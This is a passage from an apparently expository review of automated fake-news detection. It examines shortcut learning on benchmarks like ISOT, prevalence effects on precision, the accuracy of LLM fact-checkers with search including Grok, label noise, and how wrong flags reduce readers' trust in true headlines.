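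Verma suggests that the more capable model did worse because it had learned the shortcut more exactly, and so lost more accuracy when the shortcut stopped working. That is plausible, but he tried only one such model, trained it in the standard way and did no tuning. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (Iceland, 2023) offers some broader support. Iceland trained six transformers and six older kinds of classifier on headlines or short statements from each of five collections, then tested them on the other four. The transformers did best on the collections they were trained on, with up to 99.9% accuracy on ISOT. On the other collections, most F1 scores for the two transformers that transferred best were close to 50 out of 100, which Iceland equates with guessing. Two boosting methods, which add up many simple rules, transferred better. But transformers trained on one Kaggle collection transferred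 fairly well, and one of the boosting methods did very badly after training on COVID-19 stories.

Performance dropped much less on newer articles from the same outlets. When Verma trained DistilBERT on the older ISOT articles and tested it on the most recent ones, its F1 was still 0.992. House style changes slowly, so a model can still use it as a shortcut when the training and test articles are separated only by date.

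### Prevalence or a worse detector?

Some of the drop in precision from 99.3% to 70.1% comes from the lower prevalence and has nothing to do with unfamiliar topics. The linear detector's error rates make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Precision of the linear detector | 46.1% false | 11.9% false |
|---|---|---|
| With its error rates on familiar topics | 99% | 96% |
| With its error rates on new topics | 94% | 70% |

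The detector made about 63 times as many wrong flags per correct flag as before. Having more true stories per false one multiplied that ratio by about 6, and the detector's higher error rates multiplied it by about 10. Together, these changes lowered precision, the share of flags that are correct, by 29 percentage points. The change in the mix of stories alone would have lowered it by about 3 points, and the higher error rates alone by about 6.

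Verma describes this somewhat differently, concluding that prevalence and a badly placed threshold explain most of the collapse. When he randomly removed true articles from the test set until 46.1% of the remaining articles were false, F1 rose from 0.807 to 0.943. His calculation is right, but the share of the collapse attributed to prevalence depends on whether prevalence or the error rates are changed first. If only prevalence had fallen and the error rates had stayed the same, F1 would have been about 0.973. An operator who prepared only for false stories to be rarer would have expected 96% precision and got 70%.

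The error rates are higher partly because the detectors' scores shifted on the new topics, so zero was no longer a suitable threshold. With the best possible threshold, the linear detector's F1 would have been 0.889 and DistilBERT's 0.802. A team with a few hundred labelled articles on the new topic could probably reset the threshold and recover much of the lost performance, but nobody has those labels in the first hours of a breaking story.

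The rest is a real loss of discrimination, meaning that the detector got worse at telling false stories from true ones at any threshold. ROC-AUC measures this most cleanly because it doesn't depend on prevalence. For the linear detector it fell from 0.9995 to 0.987, which means the detector put about one pair in 78 in the wrong order, up from one in 2,000. For DistilBERT it fell from almost exactly 1 to 0.965, or one pair in 29. Verma prefers average precision, which fell by 5.2 points for the linear detector and 12.9 for DistilBERT. That measure isn't quite immune to changes in prevalence, although he says it is. But prevalence can account for only a little of the fall, because the linear detector's average precision was still 0.996 on the date-ordered test, where 11.3% of articles were false.

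Verma's topic test may also understate how badly a detector can do. Its true articles still came from Reuters and its false ones from flagged sites, so the shortcut still worked to some extent. The split changed several things at once, including the topic, the section an article came from and possibly the collection date, so the test can't show which of them hurt the detector's performance.

### A different collection

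In his last experiment, Verma trained the detectors on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 political statements from LIAR. The ROC-AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT, where guessing gives 0.5. The passive-aggressive classifier was right 52% of the time, less often than a program that called every statement true, which would have been right 56% of the time.

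Verma calls this the decisive test, which seems too strong. ISOT articles average 415 words and LIAR statements average 18, so the detectors faced a different kind of text as well as different sources, and Verma acknowledges that his experiment can't separate the two effects. LIAR is also hard for detectors trained on it. Iceland cites earlier work by Khan and colleagues in which BERT, the larger model that DistilBERT is based on, reached only 62% after training on LIAR with the same division into true and false. The ISOT detector's 52% should therefore be compared with 62%, not 99%.

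Still, a program that had learned to recognise falsehood should rank false statements above true ones noticeably more often than chance, even in short texts, and these barely did. The result is weaker evidence of how an ISOT detector would handle full articles from, say, a local newspaper. Verma trained on only one corpus in his audit, and his conclusions cover that corpus and others whose true and false articles come from separate publishers.

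### Do other detectors have the same problem?

The widest check is *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2025), which surveyed 248 well-cited papers on detecting misinformation, examined 87 closely, and re-ran three of the methods. Fewer than 10% of the papers tested a detector on data from its own time, and fewer than 5% tested one in real time. Among the papers on news articles, 42% trained and tested on texts about the same chosen story or stories, such as the 2016 election. These percentages describe influential papers, and newer or less cited work may be better.

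The survey also found shortcuts unrelated to wording. In the training list for one detector of misinformation websites, only 34% of the misinformation sites were still active, while all the real news sites were. A program trained on such a list could learn to label inactive sites as misinformation. The two website detectors that their developers had tested in real time both did much worse than they had in the laboratory.

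Only one of the three replications concerns a detector of false news articles, which Nasir and colleagues published in 2021. Xiao and Mayer reproduced its accuracy of 99.5% on ISOT. They then tested it on 100 recent articles from Reuters, which had supplied all its true training examples, and 100 from the *New York Times*. All 200 articles were presumed true. The detector's accuracy was 73% on the Reuters articles and 67% on the *Times* articles, which means it flagged about three in ten true stories as false.

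Next they edited half the articles in each set by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, so that the facts were wrong but the style was the same. Accuracy dropped to 51% and 49%. No program that reads only the text could be expected to notice a changed statistic, but you can't tell from a 99.5% score on ISOT that the detector has this limitation. Xiao and Mayer also argue that the detector treated the two outlets differently because of house style. The evidence for that is weaker, since some of the error rates they give are inconsistent with their accuracies. With 100 articles per outlet, the percentages are also imprecise.

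The other two replications show detectors using much less information than their descriptions suggest. One looks for troll accounts on Reddit by comparing accounts with those of known Russian trolls. Only one of its six features, how often an account commented on posts that trolls had also commented on, consistently gave more than 60% accuracy. The other rates the reliability and political leaning of whole websites from their text, traffic, web address and social media accounts. On 11 of 12 test sets, it did about as well with only the text of articles and Wikipedia pages. Xiao and Mayer couldn't try it on current websites because the code for extracting the features wasn't available.

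Missing material limits this kind of checking in general. Xiao and Mayer looked for the data and code behind 50 papers, most of them studies of Twitter, and found a complete set for only 14.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues applied the same procedure to ten public English datasets. They converted all the labels to "Real" or "Fake" and tested detectors both within each dataset and across datasets. Models trained on one dataset did well on other examples from it but poorly on the other datasets. Some of that gap may come from the labels, because the datasets have different standards for calling something fake and the conversion hides those differences. The gap therefore isn't a pure measure of distribution shift.

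Belanger (2026), in a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, argues that widely used collections of social media posts contain a lot of material from news organisations, and that this hides poor results on what ordinary users write. A platform that relied on the overall score would overestimate the detector's accuracy on posts that no editor has checked.

### Length as a shortcut

A shortcut can be as crude as word count. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a multilingual language model on Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 Urdu news items, and it reached an F1 of 0.929 on held-out items. Haroon then ran the model on Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, in which half of the 13,388 articles are false. The model flagged 13,350 of the 13,388 articles, or 99.7%, as false.

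The likely reason is that false items in Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and true ones 35. The collectors took short dispatches from news organisations and longer pieces from elsewhere. Articles in Notri-Fact average 160 to 170 words whether true or false, so a detector that had learned to treat long articles as false would flag nearly all of them. A detector trained instead on Notri-Fact, where length does not distinguish true from false, scored an F1 of 0.771 on Ax-to-Grind.

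The explanation for this failure is less certain. When Haroon cut every Ax-to-Grind item to 50 words and trained again, F1 on held-out items fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. So the detector didn't need the full difference in length to score well, though some difference remained because many true items are shorter than 50 words. Running the detector trained on shortened items on Notri-Fact would settle whether length explains the failure, but Haroon didn't do that. The two collections also differ in subject matter, with more geopolitics in one and more cricket and film in the other.

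Haroon reports a similar failure between ISOT and WELFake, a larger English collection. Accuracy was about 50% in both directions, compared with F1 scores of 1.000 and 0.986 within each collection. These results need checking, because Haroon gives a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, of 0.006 for the detector trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT. A detector that flags everything in a half-false collection gets 0.33. A score near zero would mean that almost every verdict was wrong, as would happen if the two collections used opposite codes for "true" and "false". The Urdu macro F1 has the same problem, but Haroon also reports that the detector flagged 13,350 of the 13,388 Urdu items, which is a poor result whatever the F1.

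### Unfamiliar publishers

Most of these experiments change several things at once. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduces a benchmark, misinfo-general, that tests such changes one at a time. It measures whether a detector can handle articles that differ from its training data in time, event, topic, publisher, political bias or type of misinformation. To test the effect of a new publisher, for example, it leaves all articles from certain publishers out of training and tests the detector on those.

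Detectors did particularly badly on articles from new kinds of publisher. Articles from the same publishers but a different year were easier to classify than Verhoeven and colleagues had expected, which agrees with the date-ordered test on ISOT. Both results are to be expected if detectors mostly learn how particular outlets write.

Detectors also did worse on publishers that were rare in their training data. An average over all articles can hide this because it gives the most weight to the publishers with the most articles.

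Performance also varied with publishers' political leaning. This variation and the bias against small and conservative-leaning credible sites that Bozarth and Budak suspected in 2020 suggest that a single false positive rate can be misleading even when it is correct on average. A detector might almost never flag a large agency's stories but often flag those of a small partisan site that reports accurately. Neither study establishes that every detector has the same bias, so an operator would have to measure the bias of their own detector.

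Misinfo-general contains too many articles to check by hand, so its labels are based on information about each article's publisher, a method *Yesterday's News* calls distant labelling. A true article from an unreliable site therefore has the wrong label. A detector could score well even on unfamiliar publishers by recognising the general style of unreliable sites, without judging whether any claims are true.

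### How much broader training helps

A developer could fairly object that ISOT is easy to criticize. Its true stories all come from one source, it dates from around 2016 and 2017, and nobody needs to build a detector from it alone. On this view, the remedy is to train on many publishers and test on others that the detector has never seen.

Verhoeven and colleagues report early signs that detectors can generalise better after training on a collection as large and varied as theirs. But their labels describe publishers, not individual stories. Even a modest drop in performance on unfamiliar material also matters when false stories are rare. In the topic test on ISOT, an increase of only 5 percentage points in the false positive rate made 30% of the flags wrong.

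How well a detector works on real-world data also depends on the features it uses. *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection* (2025) compares detectors that learn from the words themselves with ones that use general measures of style. The word-based detectors, including language models, generalised poorly to real-world data. Style measures did better, as did features that describe how a page makes money and encourages sharing. These are still indirect signs of an unreliable source, but they are less tied to particular outlets and news events.

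Other attempts have had limited success. Dell'Oglio and colleagues found that detectors designed to work across domains can narrow the gap but need a lot of data, and they consider large language models promising because these need few or no labelled examples. *MANTIS* (2026) presents a method that rewrites news stories with different styles, emotional tones and framing for sharing, then trains the detector on the versions that are hardest for it to classify. After training on English celebrity news, the detector correctly classified about 61% of Chinese news items, compared with 59% for a rival method. Changing language, subject and source at once is an unusually severe test, but 61% is far too low for a detector whose results have consequences.

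Doing well on a benchmark may also conflict with doing well elsewhere. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) compares two ways to use a large collection of articles labelled only by publisher. One gives each article its publisher's label. The other learns from the articles without relying on those labels. Which one worked better depended on the test, and sometimes the method that did better within a dataset did worse across datasets. A team that picks its method by benchmark score could therefore choose the wrong one.

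Keeping publishers separate in the test prevents a detector from scoring well just by recognising outlets it has already seen. But to measure whether it can tell true from false, the test must include both kinds of story from the same publisher, so that the detector can't rely on house style. Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, or matching true and false stories by outlet and topic. Such stories are much harder to collect than articles from two sets of websites, and someone has to decide, one story at a time, which of them are false.

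## Detectors that look up evidence, and who decides what is true

Most of the failures so far come from programs that learned from labelled articles how false stories tend to look. A language model that searches the web and cites what it finds doesn't have to rely on those patterns. It doesn't need training on ISOT, which could teach it to treat Reuters as true and blogs as false. If such a detector works, its defenders can argue that the case against benchmark scores applies to an outdated kind of program.

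The objection has some direct support. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on 24 collections of claims without training it on any of them. In one collection, Twitter15, the true and false tweets come from different periods. A simple classifier given only each tweet's posting time got an F1 above 80%, while GPT-4 with web search got 58%. The lower score is more believable because GPT-4 had no chance to learn which dates went with which label.

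### From claim to verdict

The detector first picks out a claim and restates it so that it makes sense on its own. This is easy for a one-sentence post but hard for a long article, which may make dozens of claims. Some claims don't contain enough information to check. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can verify without knowing which senator. Their eight human annotators examined claims from 29 collections, and each concluded that at least half of the claims they examined couldn't be properly assessed by a detector without search. In most of those collections, over a quarter of the claims remained uncheckable even with search.

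Next the detector retrieves evidence, and its accuracy depends heavily on what it finds. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests the same language models with documents found by simple word matching and with evidence selected by human annotators. The models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with the annotators' evidence. A modern search engine would probably close some of that gap.

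DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search greatly improved OpenAI's models but made Google's worse, and Google's rarely cited any page. When the researchers instead supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, GPT-4o's F1 reached 0.90 on PolitiFact's six-step scale. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time. The 0.90 therefore mostly measures how well a model can match a claim to a published answer. That ability is useful for old hoaxes that keep coming back, but the score is little evidence of how well a model would judge new ones.

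The detector then judges whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) lists 33 claims on which a system answered "not enough information" even though it had found all the reference evidence. In one case, the claim described a film as horror, the evidence described it as science fiction, and the label was "refuted". The system's answer is hard to call a mistake, because many films are both.

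Finally, the detector explains its verdict, usually with links. A link helps only if the page supports what the detector wrote. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examines AI search answers that cite YouTube videos. Even with the most lenient of three language models as judge, roughly 5% to 7% of the cited claims had no support in the video, and with the strictest, 12% to 19% had none. Most of the unsupported claims were overstated or too specific to verify, which a reader would notice only by watching the video.

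A detector can also abstain. This is sensible when the evidence is thin, but the platform still has to decide what to do with the story. If the platform lets it through and it is false, readers are no better off than if the detector had called it true. If the platform sends it to a fact-checker, that person has to spend time on it. An accuracy figure that leaves out abstentions is therefore incomplete without the share of items the detector declined to judge.

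### Claims newer than the training data

In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark to which they add newly fact-checked claims every quarter, to reduce the risk that a language model has already read the answers. The split for January to March 2026 has 1,000 claims, many with images or video. Half are acceptable as presented ("true" below), and half are false or misleading ("false"). The models could search the web but could not use sources published after the claim.

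Each model gives a score from −1 (false) to +1 (true), with 0 meaning "not enough information". The main measure is the average squared distance from the correct score. If the correct score is +1, a model that answers −1 is charged 4, and one that answers 0 is charged 1. Suppose a model can only abstain or give a full-strength verdict, and the verdict has probability $q$ of being right. Giving it is better than abstaining when

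$$4(1-q) < 1, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.75.$$

Unlike plain accuracy, which rewards guessing, this measure rewards a model for not committing to an answer when it is unsure. In the table, accuracy is the share of right answers after sorting the scores into false, uncertain and true.

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Error on true claims, with search | Error on false claims, with search |
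|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.161 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 0.277 | 0.438 |

Search raised the accuracy of all five models, including Google's, whose older models did worse with search in the tests by DeVerna and colleagues. But some models err much more on one kind of claim than the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is equivalent to completely reversing the verdict on about 16 in every 100 true claims, but only 3 in every 100 false ones. Claude Opus 4.6 is much more even, at about 4 in every 100 true claims and 5 in every 100 false ones. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this table, so it shows what was possible in early 2026, not what is possible now.

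The figures for true claims need particular caution. Fact-checkers seldom publish a "true" verdict, and only about 0.3% of the fact-checks in the source database yielded a true claim. Rothermel and colleagues therefore had language models rewrite false claims into true ones for the true half of the benchmark. They found no sign that this made the true claims easier, and the models' tendency to answer "false" suggests the same, but corrected false claims still aren't typical true news stories. The team also dropped claims on which its four labelling models disagreed strongly, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

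Gemini 3 Flash got 81% without looking anything up, even though the claims appeared a year after its training data ended. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*. They collected 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each from memory. Between 17% and 29% of each model's fact-checks closely matched the evidence in the real ones. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject that without any news from 2025, because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

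He and colleagues then kept only the 154 claims that none of the models could check from memory, and let the models search. The highest accuracy was 64%, and every model's macro F1 was below 56%. Fact-checkers had refuted 105 of the 154 claims, so a program that answered "refuted" every time would have been right 68% of the time, more often than any of the six models. (Its macro F1 would have been only 27%, because it would never have recognised a supported claim or one with too little evidence.)

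The best of these results, 64%, came from Gemini 3 Flash running in DEFAME, a program that lets a language model choose its searches step by step. Rothermel and colleagues tested the same combination on a larger set of claims and got 87%. With only 154 claims, the 64% could be off by about 8 points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of claims and labels. In the smaller set, "not enough evidence" was the right answer for about a fifth of the claims, and the easy claims had been removed.

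Either figure could be the right one for a platform. Many false stories in circulation are old ones with a new date, and a detector that rejects them from memory is useful. But the 64% is more relevant to an operator who wants to know how a detector will handle the first hours of a new event.

I would not treat more recent models as interchangeable either.

Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* reports how five mid-2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 997 recent claims that users had sent to Lenz, a fact-checking platform. All five could search the web, yet they chose the same verdict on a five-step scale for only 37% of the claims. Most disagreements were about degree, but on 34 claims (3%) one model answered "true" and another "false". At least one of the two must have been wrong, but the study has no correct answers to score against, so it measures agreement, not accuracy.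 Up to 145 of the answers listed under Claude Fable 5 came from an older model, used when Fable 5 returned nothing usable.

The disagreement matters less if a platform flags everything rated "false" or "mostly false", because the five models would then flag between 23% and 28% of the claims. If it flagged only "false", the range would be 11% to 23%, so one model would flag about twice as many claims as another.

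### Chatbots as fact-checkers on X

Users of X can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true. *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 such exchanges, describes the service as widely adopted but shallowly used. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) sampled these requests from January and February 2026. Among 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. Although Grok can search and cite sources, only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

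These verdicts also bear on the earlier idea of scoring only the posts that users report. When people asked Grok about a post they doubted, it rated the post true about as often as false. The posts users doubt therefore contain a higher share of false stories than posts in general, but also many true ones.

How often Grok is right is harder to establish. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, compares its verdicts from 2025 with those of professional fact-checkers. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version with 188 posts, in which the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%. It would be a mistake to read this as "Grok is right 58% of the time". If two professionals give the same verdict on only about six posts in ten, a chatbot can hardly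 do much better by this measure. (Some of the disagreements are between "true" and something in between, so they aren't all flat contradictions.)

Chatbots have done worst on fast-moving news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting verdicts in the first days of the June 2025 war. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), during the 2026 Middle East conflict Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered accurately, citing professional fact-checkers such as the Persian-language service Factnameh. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and reports between February 28 and April 8, about two a day. A chatbot that depends on such work can't be faster than the people who do it. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* advises against trusting Grok on any single fast-moving story, though it says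 Grok may be right more often than wrong overall.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard used only 10 claims, all false, so the test can't show how often the chatbots would reject a true one.

### What the label is attached to

All these accuracy figures depend on someone having decided what was true. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish labels on claims, on whole articles and on publishers. A claim label is the most exact, but it takes the sentence out of context. An article label covers many claims, and in some collections it simply repeats the verdict on one of them. A publisher label takes the least work to produce and is the least exact.

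Labelling stories by their publisher especially penalises detectors that look up evidence. If an unreliable site correctly reports an election result, the story is still labelled false. A detector that checks the result and calls the story true is marked wrong, while one that rejects it because it recognises the site's style is marked right. A benchmark like ISOT could therefore rank the worse detector first.

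Labelling individual claims avoids that problem, but the people who assign the labels still disagree. Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami point out in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout* that many researchers take their labels from outside organisations to keep their own biases out. Those organisations have biases too, and don't always explain their methods. Verhoeven and colleagues found that dataset makers also disagree about what to include. Some count satire as misinformation and others leave it out, so flagging the same satirical piece can be right in one benchmark and wrong in another.

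Partly false stories are a bigger difficulty, because a single label can't describe them. In *MisSpans*, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the exact words that were false in 280 fake stories, most of which crowd workers had written by altering real ones. Even when given both the fake story and the real one, all 15 language models tested had an F1 below 0.5 for finding the false words. Lenz's results show a similar weakness in the middle of the scale. All five models agreed 54% of the time when the majority answer was "true", but only 5% of the time when it was "mostly true".

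A news story can accurately report a false statement. Aïmeur and colleagues imagine a celebrity who says that turmeric cures COVID-19. A detector that checks only whether the celebrity said this will pass the story, which may help spread the falsehood. A detector that checks only whether the claim is true will flag the story, but it will also flag an article that quotes the celebrity to correct the claim. Which of these results is an error depends on what the story leads readers to believe, and a label on the sentence alone doesn't record that.

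With breaking news, the right answer can change after the detector responds. On the first evening, the best verdict on a rumour may be "not enough information". If fact-checkers establish a week later that the rumour was false, the benchmark labels it false. Rothermel and colleagues sensibly prevent models from seeing later evidence, but the labels still come from fact-checks that may rely on it. A model that rightly abstained given the evidence available at the time then loses points.

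### When the labels are wrong

Take 1,000 test items and suppose that 50 of the labels, or 5%, are wrong. A perfect detector disagrees with exactly those 50 labels, so it scores 95%. Other detectors can score higher by being wrong in the same places:

| Detector | Verdicts that are really right | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong on 2% of items, unrelated to the label mistakes | 98% | 93.2% |
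| Repeats 40 of the 50 label mistakes and adds 20 errors of its own | 94% | 97% |
| Repeats all 50 label mistakes and makes no others | 95% | 100% |

The third detector is the least accurate of the four and beats the perfect one by two points. When a detector's errors have nothing to do with the label mistakes, its expected score is

$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e,$$

where $a$ is its real accuracy and $e$ is the share of labels that are wrong.

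A detector can't learn to repeat random errors in labels it has never seen, but it can repeat systematic ones, such as those that publisher labels produce. A search-based detector may also repeat a label's error by finding the fact-check that the label came from. In tests by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. If PolitiFact had made a mistake, the model could have copied it and been marked correct.

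Five per cent is a plausible assumption. When people checked 204 of the VeriTaS labels, they agreed with 97.5% of them after sorting the scores into false, uncertain and true. That check covered only how fact-checks were turned into labels, so it would not catch mistakes by the fact-checkers themselves.

Wrong labels can lower a detector's measured recall more when false stories are rare. Suppose an operator labels a random sample of 10,000 items, 100 of them false, and gets 5% of each kind wrong. The labellers mark 95 of the false stories as false, along with 495 true ones. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 false stories, but against these labels it would appear to catch 95 of 590, a recall of 16%. Labellers would probably make fewer mistakes on plainly true stories, but even a 1% error rate would put the perfect detector's measured recall at 50%.

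### Why accuracy against labels no longer suffices

Thibault and colleagues argue that accuracy and F1 against labels are no longer enough to evaluate generative models, which give reasons along with their verdicts. Two expert annotators read the explanations that GPT-4 gave after searching the web to check political claims from the LIAR-New dataset. In 100 cases where the verdict didn't match the label, they agreed that the explanation was valid in 55 and invalid in 30, and agreed on neither judgment in the other 15. In 100 cases where the verdict did match, they agreed that the explanation was valid in 76 and invalid in 1.

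Some of the mismatches are trivial. For the claim "Vietnam is a place" in FEVER, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia, the model's output was that Vietnam is not just a place but a country. Others are more serious, such as a LIAR-New statement that was labeled "false" because it came with a fake video, even though the statement didn't mention the video and was true on its own.

If a detector matched 70% of the LIAR-New labels and its explanations were valid at the rates above, then out of every 100 verdicts, both annotators would accept the explanations for about 53 of the 70 that match the labels and 17 of the 30 that don't, for a total of 70. If all the unresolved cases were valid too, the total would be 90. This fits the paper's conclusion that accuracy against labels is a reasonable lower bound on performance and a very poor upper one. A gap of a few points between two such detectors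 may therefore reflect only which one worded its answers more like the labels.

As a partial remedy, Thibault and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each explanation with a professional fact-check and score the contradiction between them from 0 to 10. When scores of 3 or less counted as acceptable, GPT-4 agreed with the human judgments 68% of the time. The two humans had initially agreed with each other 60% of the time. The 68% is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those same judgments. The counts for LIAR-New also include 131 valid explanations and 31 invalid ones, so if the test used all of them, an evaluator that approved everything would have agreed 81% of the time. The researchers don't recommend the tool as a main measure.

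Their broader proposal, Evaluation Quality Assurance, is more modest and probably more useful. Before relying on a score, researchers should read at least 25 random examples that the detector got right and 25 that it got wrong, with the input, output and label for each. They should also test the data for shortcuts and uncheckable claims, and report any problems they couldn't rule out. Reading 50 examples is enough to notice quickly if half the "errors" are defensible answers, though not to measure the error rate precisely.

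### Which of the earlier problems remain

Evidence-based detectors largely avoid the problem of house style, at least when they haven't been trained on the benchmark. They should also cope better with unfamiliar publishers and topics, since they can look them up. But *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* cites earlier work that questioned whether fact-checking models base their verdicts on the evidence they receive. Without search, most of the models that Rothermel and colleagues tested leaned heavily towards calling claims false. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a similar lean in a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. At one threshold, the model caught 92% of the false or mostly false PolitiFact claims but also flagged 48% of the true or mostly true ones.

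Distribution shift remains a problem for these detectors, but the difficult stories are now those on which nobody has yet published reliable evidence, which is when false stories do much of their spreading. Almost all the models tested on VeriTaS did worst on video, and GPT-5.2 made noticeably larger errors outside English. Leakage also remains a problem, although researchers can reduce it by using recent claims and blocking later sources.

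Looking up evidence doesn't change the arithmetic of rare false stories. Suppose a detector flags 4% of true claims and catches 95% of false ones, which is roughly how Claude Opus 4.6 would perform on VeriTaS if all its errors were complete reversals. At 1% prevalence, about 19% of the detector's flags would be right. That is a lower share than for the simple 98% detector described earlier, because this detector's false positive rate is twice as high.

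An operator cannot easily avoid unreliable verdicts by acting only on confident ones. In Lenz's study, five models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in 76% of their answers, including many on which they disagreed with each other. The models agreed more on claims where all five were confident, so the ratings are somewhat informative. But to set a confidence threshold, an operator would need to know how often answers at each confidence level are correct, and that again requires labels that people can trust.

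## What happens when a true story is flagged

When a detector wrongly flags a true story, the platform may remove or bury it, and readers never see it. If the platform only labels the story, readers see it but may not believe it. Most experiments study labels, because it is much easier to show people a true headline with a wrong verdict attached than to measure what they would have learned from a story that never reached them.

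### Readers tend to follow a wrong flag

The simplest of these experiments used an imaginary detector. Tafur and Sarkar, in *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, asked 40 people to sort 40 short articles, half of them fake, into real and fake. Each person judged half the articles unaided and half with a verdict from a simulated detector that was right 70% of the time. The table gives the share of articles that participants judged correctly:

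| | Real articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict shown | 58.0% | 63.0% |
| Correct verdict shown | 72.1% | 85.7% |
| Wrong verdict shown | 34.2% | 50.8% |
| All verdicts, right and wrong | 60.8% | 75.3% |

When the detector flagged a real article as fake, participants agreed with it about two-thirds of the time. Their overall accuracy was still higher with the detector (68.0%) than without it (60.5%), but most of the improvement was on fake articles, and accuracy on real ones rose by less than 3 points. These figures imply that a detector that flagged more than about 37% of real articles would leave readers worse at recognising real news than if they had no detector.

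The sample was small, and only six real articles were wrongly flagged. Participants also knew their task was to spot fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw real fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, some could click to reveal those fact-checks, and some saw fact-checks by humans.

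ChatGPT rated only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true. It rated 4 as false and gave no definite verdict on the other 13. Belief in the 4 wrongly flagged headlines was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks than among people who saw only the headlines (95% interval 6.9 to 18.7). Willingness to share those 4 headlines was not significantly lower.

Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks narrowed the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 4.5 points, which could be chance. Human fact-checks widened it by 18 points, mainly because they raised belief in true headlines by almost 16. Besides wrongly flagging some true headlines, ChatGPT failed to give readers the confirmation that a better checker would have given them.

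DeVerna told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that the version of ChatGPT used in the study is "now outdated". An experiment with a newer model suggests that it fixes about half of the problem. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, gave 705 Americans chatbots built on GPT-5.1 with web search. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news sources and the other on right-leaning ones. In the first study participants used both, and in the second they chose one.

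| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbots correctly confirmed between 80% and 91% of the true headlines, compared with 15% for ChatGPT 3.5. Wrong flags were therefore much rarer, but a wrong flag on a true headline still lowered trust at least as much as a correct flag on a false one, perhaps because people trusted the true headlines more to begin with and so had more trust to lose.

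Nobody in this experiment rated the headlines a second time without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from asking twice. Asking twice can't explain why opposite verdicts on true headlines moved trust by about a point in opposite directions. But the headlines that the chatbots got wrong may have been easier to doubt than the rest. The "unverifiable" row matters for detectors that abstain, because in the first study even an inconclusive answer lowered trust in true headlines by more than half a point.

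### Does it matter who or what issued the flag?

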